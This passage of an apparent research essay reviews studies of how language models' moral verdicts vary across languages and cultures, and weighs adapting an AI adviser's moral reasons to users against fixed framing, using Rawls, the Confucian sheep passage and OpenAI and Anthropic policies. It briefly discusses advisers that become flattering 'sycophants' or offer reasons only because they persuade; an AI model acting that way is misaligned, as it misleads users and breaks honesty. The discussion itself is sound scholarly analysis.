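The researchers wanted to know whether such changes come from the language of the dilemma or the language in which the model writes its reasoning. They took 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, adapted 1,048 from a Chinese collection, and used language models to translate each set into the other language. Nine models then judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language.

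Switching the language a model reasoned in changed the share of narrators it blamed by about 7 percentage points on average, and switching the language of the story changed it by about 3.5. These averages understate how many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Depending on the model, between 16% and 37% of verdicts changed with the language on the set of stories where that model was less consistent.

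Most models were more lenient in Chinese, which moved them further from Chinese opinion. In the Chinese dilemmas, people judged the narrator to be in the wrong half the time, while the models did so only about 30% of the time. The leniency may have little to do with culture, since the models' reasoning was about a quarter as long in Chinese.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much considerations such as care, loyalty and authority affected each model's verdicts. The order of importance stayed much the same across languages (an average correlation of 0.88), but the overall severity of the verdicts changed. These estimates are indirect evidence about the models' reasons, because they are based on which stories the models judged harshly, not on the explanations they wrote. The paper also reports individual cases in which the reasoning switched to a different moral outlook.

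*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed models' explanations as well as their verdicts. The researchers gave dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish to 13 models that anyone can download. Verdicts again varied considerably between languages. The researchers then had a second model score how much each explanation from the best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism had the most weight in five of the six languages, with 38% to 56% of the total. Appeals to divine command had 3% or less in every language, including Arabic, and the Chinese explanations showed no clear emphasis on the group or on social harmony.

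Hindi was the exception, with deontology the most common at 38%. This may not reflect adaptation to South Asian ideas of duty, since the models' verdicts in Hindi were the furthest from those of native speakers. On dilemmas that people had judged in their own languages, the models' agreement with them was 0.75 out of 1 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The classification of the explanations is also less certain than the verdicts, because a human expert checked only 40 explanations, all in English or Hindi.

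The models' verdicts therefore changed more than their reasons did. The models sometimes gave Chinese and English speakers different advice for much the same kinds of reason. An adviser using adaptive framing would do the reverse, giving both groups the same advice about the paternity test but explaining it differently.

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared a model's answers with public opinion in far more places. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate 13 actions from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). They took the questions from two large international surveys and used the languages of each country's survey. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers.

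The ratings varied between languages, but they matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model also understated the differences between Western and non-Western countries, mainly on personal matters such as abortion, divorce and casual sex, where its ratings stayed within the Western range in every language. It rated bribery and tax cheating as wrong almost without exception, and more harshly than people do. Its ratings of political violence were more permissive than public opinion and varied more between countries.

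On personal matters, one passage in the paper describes the model as stricter than people outside the West, while another implies that it was more permissive. Because the model gave only numbers, the study can't show whether the model's reasons would have changed with the language.

How a user describes a problem may affect how much a chatbot's moral advice varies by language. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings in nine languages. The ratings differed most across languages when a story hinted that an institution might fail someone but left the outcome uncertain. When the story stated the failure outright, they differed no more than they did for ordinary dilemmas between individuals. A chatbot's advice on whether to report a colleague to the police could therefore depend more on the user's language when the question is vague than when the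 user explains that the police take bribes.

### Models' estimates of national values

A model that gives much the same reasons in every language might still contain information about what people in different countries value, and could use it if prompted. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026) is the largest test of this. It compared models' estimates with questionnaire answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries.

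In *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, Dolan (2026) describes how participants rated, from 1 to 5, statements about six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked several OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate the same statements, and ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

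The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were furthest from people's answers in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models still underestimated non-Western values when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and asked the models the same questions in the local languages. A questionnaire based on a different theory of morality, with data from 63 countries, produced a similar pattern.

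Some of the error may come from the human data. The main survey was online, so its participants may be better educated and more globally connected than other people in their countries. People in some countries also tend to give higher ratings than people in others, and a model that did not reproduce this tendency would seem to underestimate their values.

To choose a framing, an adviser needs to know which values people in a country rate highest, not the exact ratings. Suppose people somewhere rate purity at 4.3 and care at 4.1. A model that estimated 3.8 for purity and 3.6 for care would still rank purity first, but one that estimated 3.6 and 4.2 would wrongly put care first. The study suggests that the second kind of error is likely, because the models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity and equality. Purity is the closest of the six values to religious ethics, so a chatbot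 that relied on these estimates might leave out religious reasons where people would welcome them.

Other results seem more encouraging. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models how acceptable people in 55 countries find 19 kinds of behaviour. Estimates from the best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a correlation of 0.90 with survey answers. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found near-zero or negative correlations for many older or smaller models, so the newer ones are clearly better. But the average correlation in *EvalMORAAL* was 0.82 for Western regions and only 0.61 for the rest.

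A high correlation is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the calculation pools behaviours as well as countries. People in most countries condemn bribery more than divorce, so a model that reflected this pattern could score quite well even if it gave identical answers for Sweden and Pakistan.

### Naming the country in the prompt

The simplest way to make a model adapt is to name a country in the prompt, which researchers call cultural prompting. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, using OpenAI models that are now out of date. Their method, which *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reuses and describes, places each country on a two-dimensional map of cultural values based on answers to ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness,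 social trust and national pride.

Tao and colleagues found that when they named no country, language models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They then told the models to answer as an average person from each of 107 countries and territories. For the later models, this brought the answers closer to local ones in 71% to 81% of places, depending on the model. In the rest, it did not help or made the match worse.

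Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared how four more recent models advise a user from a given country with how they answer when pretending to be an average person from there. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language, such as Spanish in Mexico and Arabic in Jordan. The prompt either gave only the question in the local language, added that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

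The researchers measured the distance between each model's answer and the spread of human answers, from 0 (identical) to 1. When they asked in English without naming a country, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt reduced this distance. Negative numbers mean the models' answers moved further from local opinion.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
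|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language made three of the four models slightly less accurate. The second prompt, which is the closest to what a user might type, changed the answers but helped little. GPT-5.4's answers moved by an average of 0.166 but ended up only 0.007 closer to local opinion. Each model answered each question once per prompt, so some of the movement may be random.

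Three of the models did best when asked for a forecast, which suggests that they contain some information about national opinion that doesn't shape their advice when a user only mentions a country. It is debatable whether it should, since someone who says "I am from Egypt" has not asked for advice that reflects Egyptian opinion. A developer who wants to adapt the advice could have the model forecast local opinion first and then choose a framing.

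Such forecasts capture broad contrasts better than fine ones. They improved most on religious questions and in countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, where opinion differs strongly from the models' usual answers. They did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy, and they improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's forecasts for those three countries were less accurate than its ordinary English answers. The Jais model, although built for Arabic, forecast Arab opinion less accurately than all four general models.

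Even a model that knew a country perfectly would not reach a distance of zero, because it gives one answer and people in the country disagree. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, either answer is 0.5 away from them. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how well models match whole populations, although a chatbot advises one person at a time.

### How often the guess must be right

Suppose that a fixed framing based on widely shared reasons leads 55% of users to accept a piece of advice. A framing that matches the user's moral outlook raises this to 60%, and one that matches somebody else's lowers it to 40%. These figures are invented. If the system guesses the user's outlook correctly with probability *p*, the share of users who accept adapted advice is:

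0.60*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.40 + 0.20*p*

Adapting does better than the fixed framing when 0.40 + 0.20*p* is greater than 0.55, which simplifies to *p* > 0.75, so the system has to be right more than three times out of four.

| Correct guesses | Accept adapted advice | Accept fixed framing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 65% | 53% | 55% |
| 75% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 58% | 55% |

More generally, the break-even accuracy is the loss from a wrong match divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one. With a loss of 15 points and a gain of 5, it is 15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.75. If a wrong match lost only 5 points, the system would need to be right just over half the time. The experiments on matched arguments suggest that the threshold is high, because several found little benefit from a good match and more harm from a bad one. If a good match adds nothing, adapting isn't worthwhile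 at any level of accuracy.

Knowing a user's country is unlikely to be enough to reach 75%. Suppose 60% of people in one country respond best to role-based advice, compared with 40% in another. A big survey would easily detect this large cultural difference. But if a chatbot gave role-based advice to everyone in the first country, four in ten users would not get the kind of advice they respond to best, and only 52% would accept the advice.

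Taras and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. At that level, a system that knew every country's average exactly, and used it to guess which of two framings suits each user, would be right about 65% of the time. This rough calculation assumes that a single value decides which framing suits a person, that the value follows a bell curve within and between countries, and that each framing suits half of all people. For the system to be right 75% of the time, half of the variation would have to lie between countries.

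Actual systems would do worse because some of their information about countries is wrong. If a system had one country in five the wrong way round, and these errors were spread evenly, its accuracy would drop from 65% to about 59%.

Language is usually even weaker evidence. In the survey data that Vicario and colleagues used, all interviews in 12 Latin American countries and territories were in Spanish, and all those in seven Arab countries were in Arabic. A chatbot that went by language alone would treat a Chilean like a Guatemalan and a Tunisian like an Iraqi. But the interviews in the Philippines were in seven languages, so such a chatbot might treat neighbours there as members of different cultures.

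A user's description of the problem can be much better evidence of which framing to use than their nationality. A man who asks how to do right by his father "as the eldest son" has shown that the role matters to him, whatever his nationality. A system could adapt its framing only when users give such clues and use the fixed framing for everyone else. With the invented figures, if one user in five gave a clue that let the system guess correctly 90% of the time, acceptance of the advice would rise from 55% to 58% among those users and to 55.6% across all users.

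## Arguments for adapting the framing and for keeping it fixed

Even if a chatbot always guessed its users' moral outlooks correctly, it might be wrong to act on those guesses. Giving people different reasons for the same advice might persuade more of them but treat some of them unfairly. A gentler tone, a different moral reason and a different recommendation also raise different objections.

### Four policies

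Suppose a woman has promised to help her cousin move house on Saturday, and a friend then offers her a concert ticket for the same day. An adviser could follow any of four policies when people ask about this.

| Policy | What differs between users | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt nothing | Only the language | Everyone reads "Help your cousin. You promised." |
| Adapt the wording | Tone, length and examples | Some users read "It's a shame about the concert, but you did promise." |
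| Adapt the reasons | The kind of moral reason | Some users read that promises are binding, others that relatives should be able to rely on one another |
| Adapt the verdict | What the user should do | Some users read that they should help the cousin, others that they may go to the concert |

Adaptive framing is the policy of adapting the reasons. Fixed framing rules that out but leaves room for different wording.

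The boundaries between translating advice, reframing it and changing it are not sharp. Chinese has separate everyday words for an older and a younger brother, so a chatbot translating advice about "your brother" may have to mention seniority where the English version did not. Changing the reasons given for advice can also change what people do later. A woman who helps her cousin because promises are binding has the same reason to keep a promise to a colleague. If she helps because relatives should be able to rely on one another, that reason does not apply to the colleague.

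Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software that would adapt the verdict. Users would enter their own values, such as concern for animals or for fair pay, and the software would gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fitted those values. They modelled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the last three qualities but drop the single moral standard for everybody. When their adviser recommends a restaurant to a woman, it means that she ought to choose it if she holds the principles she entered. A strict utilitarian's adviser would consider only expected utility, while a religious person's might weigh that against religious duties. They argue that an adviser has to work this way to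 respect people's autonomy as moral judges.

### The case for adapting the reasons

Adaptive framing is a more modest proposal, and the case for it rests on three claims:

- Advice helps people only if they can understand it.
- People understand reasons from their own tradition best.
- Different traditions often support the same verdict, so an adviser can change its reasons without changing what it tells people to do.

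Someone who does not understand the reasons for a piece of advice can only obey or ignore it, and can't tell whether it still applies when circumstances change. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* raises a similar objection to advisers built on the user's values. If users don't need to understand how their values lead to the recommendation, their moral abilities will probably not improve, and without the adviser they would make the same decisions as before.

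But people can understand a reason without accepting it. An atheist knows what "God forbids it" means, and a devout Christian can follow a utilitarian calculation. The need to be understood is a reason for advice to avoid technical language and obscure doctrines, but a much weaker reason to avoid arguments from other traditions. The case for adapting the framing depends on the stronger claim that advice should give users reasons they already accept. This is harder to defend, since people sometimes learn from reasons that had never occurred to them. The experiments with bare recommendations also found that advice can influence people without giving any reasons, though this doesn't mean the advice helps them.

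Familiar reasons have the advantage that users can check them as well as follow them easily. A Catholic who reads that the parable of the Good Samaritan requires her to lend her brother money can judge whether the parable implies that, but she may have no way to judge an estimate of everyone's welfare.

Adapting the framing is difficult because many people have no single tradition. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that few people think of themselves as utilitarians or Kantians, and that some would not know what the words mean. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change and are frequently implicit.

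People may also draw on several traditions. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people about their ideal AI. The African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups. This fits earlier research in which African Americans saw themselves as both independent and connected to others, and moved between the two views depending on the situation. The survey was not about moral advice, but people could easily move between ethical traditions in the same way. A woman might think about her mother in terms of filial duty and about her charity donations in terms of lives saved. An adviser that always used a Confucian framing with her would suit her when she asked about her mother but puzzle her when she asked about her donations.

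The claim that traditions often agree on the verdict resembles an argument the political philosopher John Rawls made in *Political Liberalism* (1993), that citizens with very different religious and philosophical beliefs can reach an "overlapping consensus" on principles of justice. A Catholic may support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Both support it for moral reasons and would continue to even if their own side became powerful enough to persecute the others. Similarly, a Kantian, a Confucian and a utilitarian could all tell the woman to help her cousin.

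Rawls meant this consensus to cover basic political principles, which people have to share because they live under the same institutions. He expected them to go on disagreeing about many other matters, and most personal advice concerns those matters. People also usually ask a chatbot for moral advice when they feel torn, rather than about clear wrongs such as stealing from a relative. Traditions often diverge on the questions that leave people torn, so they may agree most on the questions where people least need advice.

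Temptation is an important exception. A student who wants to copy a friend's essay knows that every tradition condemns it, and her problem is finding the will to do her own work. An adviser could give her whichever honest reason would mean most to her without risk of changing the verdict. In principle, this is the situation that most favours adaptive framing, although the robots that warned people not to cheat had little success with any kind of reason.

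### The case for giving everyone the same reasons

Defenders of fixed framing can appeal to fairness, sincerity, the danger of stereotyping and the need for advice that corrects people. Refuting one of these arguments would not refute the others.

Fairness seems to require similar advice in similar cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, states that models helping people make decisions should ignore irrelevant demographic details and apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations. In its example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem gets the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

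Adapting reasons to nationality could break such a rule even if the verdict never changed. If a man in Britain and a man in Pakistan each asked a chatbot whether he may read his sister's diary, it might tell the man in Britain that she has a right to privacy, and the man in Pakistan that reading it would bring discord into the family. Both might leave the diary alone, but only the man in Britain would have heard that his sister has a right, and he may remember it when the question is whether she can choose her own job.

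But equal treatment can mean treating people differently. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, describes an analogy from the philosopher Lao Siguang, in which it is fair to ask stronger workers to carry more stones. Similarly, a teacher can explain fractions to one pupil with slices of cake and to another with coins without being unfair to either. Some differences between users also give them different reasons for acting. A man who has vowed never to drink, for example, has a reason to refuse wine that other guests lack. The objection from fairness is therefore weak against an adviser that responds to what users say about their commitments, but much stronger against one that infers those commitments from a name or location.

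A second worry is that an adviser should not offer a reason merely because it will persuade. Rawls discussed a similar practice, "reasoning from conjecture", in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). This means arguing from what we take to be other people's beliefs, which we do not share, to show them that they can accept a conclusion on their own terms. Rawls allowed it if it was sincere and not manipulative, and he thought the speaker should openly admit to not holding the premises. By this standard, an adviser who does not believe in God could say "Your faith seems to treat debts as sacred, so you may have your own reason to repay this one", but not "God wants you to repay it".

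A chatbot may not believe anything, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to be sincere. A practical alternative is to ask how users would react if they compared answers. If a chatbot had told one friend that only the rule mattered and another that only the family mattered, they could reasonably conclude that it was telling each of them whatever would persuade them. They would have less to complain about if both answers had said only that the reason "may matter to you".

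Choosing between good reasons can also be ordinary tact. If the woman's promise is binding and her cousin would also be upset, an adviser may mention whichever reason she is more likely to care about, because both are true and the adviser could give either to anyone. Religious reasons are different because a general-purpose chatbot cannot tell believers, but not others, that God commands something unless it makes clear that it is speaking from within the user's faith.

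The third argument is that guessing someone's tradition stereotypes them. For example, a chatbot might base its advice to a man called Wei on the duties of a son because of his name. Ge and colleagues, whose study compares cultural groups, warn against treating these groups as uniform. They note that people in some regions of China think of themselves in more independent terms than people in others.

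Fixed framing also relies on a guess, that everyone can be addressed in the same terms. Terms written by a company in California will probably suit Californians better than Indonesians. A user in Jakarta who keeps hearing about personal autonomy could fairly say that the advice was written for someone else. Stereotyping her would still be a somewhat worse mistake, because most people would rather be mistaken for a member of the general public than for a typical member of their ethnic group. If a bad match does more harm than a good match does good, adaptive framing also has to be right about most users to be of any net benefit. But the objection to stereotyping only supports a fixed framing based on a broad set of shared reasons, not a narrow Western one that is merely familiar to its designers.

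Finally, an adviser that mirrors its users cannot correct them. Myers and Everett warn against such "AI-powered sycophants" and describe the incentives that might lead developers to build them. Developers should want an adviser to give good advice, but they also want people to use it, and pleasing users can increase their trust while making the advice worse. Myers and Everett also doubt that developers would, or even should, build the personalised advisers that Giubilini and Savulescu imagined.

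The best reply is that an adviser can correct people by appealing to their own values. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of someone who cares about the environment but throws a cup in the wrong bin because she does not know what it is made of. Another example is people who sincerely believe in equality but whose racist intuitions distort their judgments. An adviser built entirely on these people's own principles would tell them they were mistaken. Myers and Everett accept that it would be worthwhile to help people apply their own outlook properly. People may also accept criticism more easily when they already hold the standard behind it.

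This sort of correction does not extend to the principles themselves. If a man believes that he is entitled to choose his adult sister's husband, an adviser that applied his principles would help him do it. An adviser that adapted only its reasons would instead tell him to leave the choice to her, and then look for a reason he might accept. If he is Catholic, it could point out that his Church regards free consent as essential to marriage. If nothing in his outlook supported the advice, the adviser would need to give him a reason from outside it.

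*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the view of some philosophers that advisers should ask questions that help people examine their assumptions, instead of giving answers as moral authorities. A questioning adviser flatters its users less and does not have to reach a verdict. But even an open question frames the problem. "What would a good brother do?" invites an answer about roles, while "Would you want everyone to behave like this?" invites one about rules.

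### The father who stole a sheep

All of these arguments are easier to manage when the traditions agree on what to do. Passage 13.18 of the *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, gives an example of disagreement. The governor of She tells Confucius about an upright man in his village who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that among upright people in his own village, fathers and sons do not expose each other's wrongdoing, and that uprightness lies in this.

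Translators disagree about how much the son does for his father. In an older English version, father and son each "conceals the misconduct" of the other, while Huang prefers to say that they do not disclose it. The difference matters to anyone who might follow the advice, because a son can keep quiet without hiding the sheep or lying to its owner.

Suppose two brothers discover that their father has stolen a neighbour's sheep, and each privately asks the same chatbot whether to report him. One writes in Chinese and mentions how much he respects his father. The other, who has lived abroad for years, writes in English and mentions the law.

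A chatbot that adapted its verdict might tell one brother to stay silent and the other to call the police. On Giubilini and Savulescu's account, both answers could be correct, because each follows from the principles of the brother who receives it. This will not satisfy the neighbour, whose claim to the sheep does not depend on which brother asked or in what language. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the software could take account of the values of a partner or close friend when a decision affects that person. But nobody has asked the neighbour for his values, and the people with the most to lose from a moral decision are often strangers to the user.

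If the chatbot adapted only its reasons, it would give both brothers the same verdict, but it would first have to choose that verdict. If it chose reporting, it would need a reason suited to the brother who thinks in terms of filial duty. Huang's account of the modern debate includes one. Defenders of Confucius compare love within the family to the root of a tree and love for other people to its branches, so damaging the root also kills the branches. Critics accept the comparison but conclude that a family should treat a diseased root instead of concealing it. The chatbot could honestly offer the critics' argument, but it would mislead the brother if it let him think Confucius had taught it.

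A chatbot that gave both brothers the same advice would take one side, but the brother who disagreed could at least see that it had.

Huang proposes a third reading of the passage, which would give the brothers more to agree on. He argues that, for Confucius, an upright person also makes others upright. In another early text, Confucius calls a student shallow for equating filial piety with obedience, and says that a father whose child challenges him will not act improperly. On Huang's reading, the son keeps the theft private because that gives him the best chance of persuading his father to put things right.

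The chatbot could then tell both brothers to speak to their father privately and get him to return the sheep. The one who respects his father would do his duty as a son, and the one who respects the law would get the neighbour's property back. The traditions overlap here, and this is probably the best advice to start with. If the father refuses, an impartial rule favours reporting him, whereas Huang holds that even today a son should not disclose his father's wrongdoing. The chatbot must then choose between the traditions or admit that they conflict.

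It might try to soften the verdict by saying that reporting a parent is admirable but not compulsory. One defence of Confucius that Huang discusses offers some support for this, since it holds that neither law nor morality should demand what most people cannot bring themselves to do. But, as Huang observes, this would make the son who testified especially praiseworthy, and Confucius plainly did not admire him. Such a compromise might be sensible advice, but it would not represent either side's view.

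The passage also illustrates the risk of guessing a user's view from their culture. The governor and Confucius disagreed although they were near neighbours by modern standards. The recent debate began when one Chinese scholar, Liu Qingping, criticised Confucius's view as a source of corruption in Chinese society, and another, Guo Qiyong, defended it. Europeans have been divided too. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates is astonished that a man is prosecuting his own father over a death. A chatbot that assumed Chinese people favour family loyalty and Greeks favour impartial justice would be wrong about both Liu and Socrates.

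### Three compromises

One compromise is to keep the verdict fixed and adapt only the explanation. The adviser would decide what to recommend on the same grounds for everyone, then look for a reason that might appeal to the user. To meet Rawls's condition of openness, it would also have to state the actual grounds. It might tell the student with the copied essay that passing off other people's work is dishonest, and that her faith, if it matters to her, gives her a further reason to be truthful.

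This approach keeps the advantages of familiar reasons without hiding anything, and it protects third parties from changes in the verdict. But it makes the answer longer, and the benefit may be small, since even a good reason added little to a bare recommendation in the experiments on judgment. The developer also still has to make the hardest decision, which is choosing the grounds for the verdict. In the sheep example, using "the same grounds for everyone" would mean deciding between Confucius and the governor of She before either brother asked for advice.

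An AI could also present several traditions side by side. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared AI advice with Kwame Anthony Appiah's, recommends this in an article in Knowledge at Wharton, which his business school publishes. He suggests asking an AI how a liberal would deal with a dilemma, how a conservative would, and what the pope would say. He hopes this might help overcome social divisions.

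This is a good solution in the case of the sheep. Both brothers would learn that thoughtful people have disagreed about their problem for more than two thousand years, that nearly all of them would want the sheep returned, and that they disagree about what to do if the father refuses. The adviser would not have to guess anything about either brother. It would still have to choose which traditions to include, and a list of a liberal, a conservative and a pope would seem odd in Hanoi. It would also have to describe those traditions accurately, which would be hard for models that often misjudge what people outside the West value.

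For most everyday questions, a survey of traditions would be excessive. The woman with the concert ticket wants to know whether she may go. Reading five perspectives would waste her time if they all supported keeping her promise, and if they disagreed, she could pick whichever one allowed her to go. People can also look for a convenient answer among human advisers, but that takes longer.

The remaining compromise is to let users choose a tradition openly. They could ask for Confucian or Catholic advice, and the adviser would answer from within that tradition and say so. This removes the stereotyping, because users choose the tradition themselves. It also deals with insincerity, because "a Confucian would say" does not commit the adviser to Confucianism. People who could not name a tradition might answer questions about particular cases instead. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine software that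 would work out a set of moral rules from such answers and save them for later use.

Remembering a user's chosen tradition could be a weakness. If values change, as *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* argues, a setting that someone chose at 20 may not reflect her views at 35, and she may have forgotten that it exists. Choosing a tradition for a single question avoids this but makes it easier to choose for the wrong reasons. The brother who does not want to report his father, for example, could choose Confucianism only because he expects it to support his decision.

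An adviser could discourage this by telling users when the choice of tradition has changed the verdict. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that their software might rank several options by how well they fit the user's standards. A similar list could show which recommendations hold under every tradition and which depend on the one selected. For example, "speak to your father first" would appear under every tradition, but "do not report him" under only some. The adviser would also need limits, because a tradition the user chooses freely can still be unjust to people who did not choose it.

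### What developers tell their models to do

The leading developers have published rules relevant to these choices, though none is specifically about ethical traditions. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to generally respond to moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing the relevant laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without taking a stance. But models should clearly state that fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery and genocide are wrong, and should answer straightforwardly where there is no real moral ambiguity. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026, and the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule.

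This comes closest to setting out traditions side by side, and OpenAI's guidance on personal dilemmas is similar. When a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, the approved answer begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when her feelings started to change. Simply telling her to leave him counts as a violation. A son who asked about his father and the sheep would presumably get some relevant considerations and a question or two.

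OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. In the lottery experiment, for example, ChatGPT took a stance when the researchers asked it directly how to split the prize.

The rule also leaves open whose acceptance of a view should count. Under it, models should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but acceptance of moral views varies from country to country. A model that used acceptance in the user's own country would be adapting its answer to location, while one that used worldwide acceptance would often give little space to views that most people in the user's country hold.

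An adviser that declines to take a stance is also making a cultural assumption, that individuals should work out moral decisions for themselves. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it. That does not show that they want firmer moral advice, but some users who ask about a family problem may see "only you can decide" as a refusal to help.

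OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models may pick up a preferred tone or style from context, but that truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks, so that any such change is visible. OpenAI also promises that personalisation and localisation in its own products, including ChatGPT, will not override the rules on truthfulness and objectivity, except where the law requires it.

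Applied to moral advice, this would allow a chatbot to adapt its wording without being asked, but not to change its verdict based on a guess about the user's nationality. Moral reasons are harder to place because they fall between wording and verdict. Mentioning family to a man who has just described himself as the eldest son looks like a response to context. But mentioning only family, and leaving out reasons based on rules or consequences, comes close to the "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" that OpenAI prohibits when a model is pursuing its own agenda.

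A tradition that the user openly chooses fits OpenAI's rules best, since users may explicitly ask for advice from a particular point of view. But companies that build products on OpenAI's models may also ask for one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know this. A company could presumably build a Confucian or utilitarian adviser in the same way. The developer's choice of tradition would then be hidden from the person taking the advice, which is what openness was supposed to prevent.

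OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave, so that its rules would reflect more than its staff's opinions. Respondents largely agreed with the *Model Spec*, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. This resembles a search for an overlapping consensus, but on how a chatbot should behave. People who disagree completely about euthanasia can still agree that a chatbot should present both sides of the debate.

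Anthropic relies more on its models' judgment. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values it wants them to have. It said in the announcement that, apart from a few absolute prohibitions, it prefers to explain its reasons to the models rather than give them lists of rules. It wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement. It also wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty and to speak frankly to users while treating them as adults who can decide what is good for them. Honesty and frankness would count against offering a reason only because it suits the listener. But the announcement sets out no procedure for choosing between traditions, so Claude must largely judge for itself how to explain a piece of advice to a particular user.

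In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor whose biography also lists a position at Anthropic, reads the constitution as a work of Aristotelian virtue ethics. He also sees the influence of Rawls. Under the constitution, Claude should show "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, which means offering balanced perspectives instead of advocacy. Rozenshtein interprets this as an attempt to find principles that people with different outlooks can all accept.

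Rozenshtein doubts that the framework will transfer easily to other cultures. Its emphasis on privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing is distinctively Western, while many traditions put family, community or harmony first. Virtue ethics also traditionally presupposes a community with a shared idea of the good life, which a chatbot's users around the world do not have. According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic concedes in the document that its approach is not fully neutral between ethical positions. He expects other countries to respond by training models on different values. Moral advice would then vary between products instead of within one, and the advice people got would depend on which models their government or employer allowed.

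Relying on judgment also makes it harder to check whether a model treats its users alike. Anthropic accepts that specific rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable. A researcher could ask ChatGPT the sheep question from ten countries and check the answers against OpenAI's published rule. If Claude gave ten different answers, they might reflect a wise reading of ten different people or a crude guess about where they lived, and the researcher might not be able to tell which from the answers alone.
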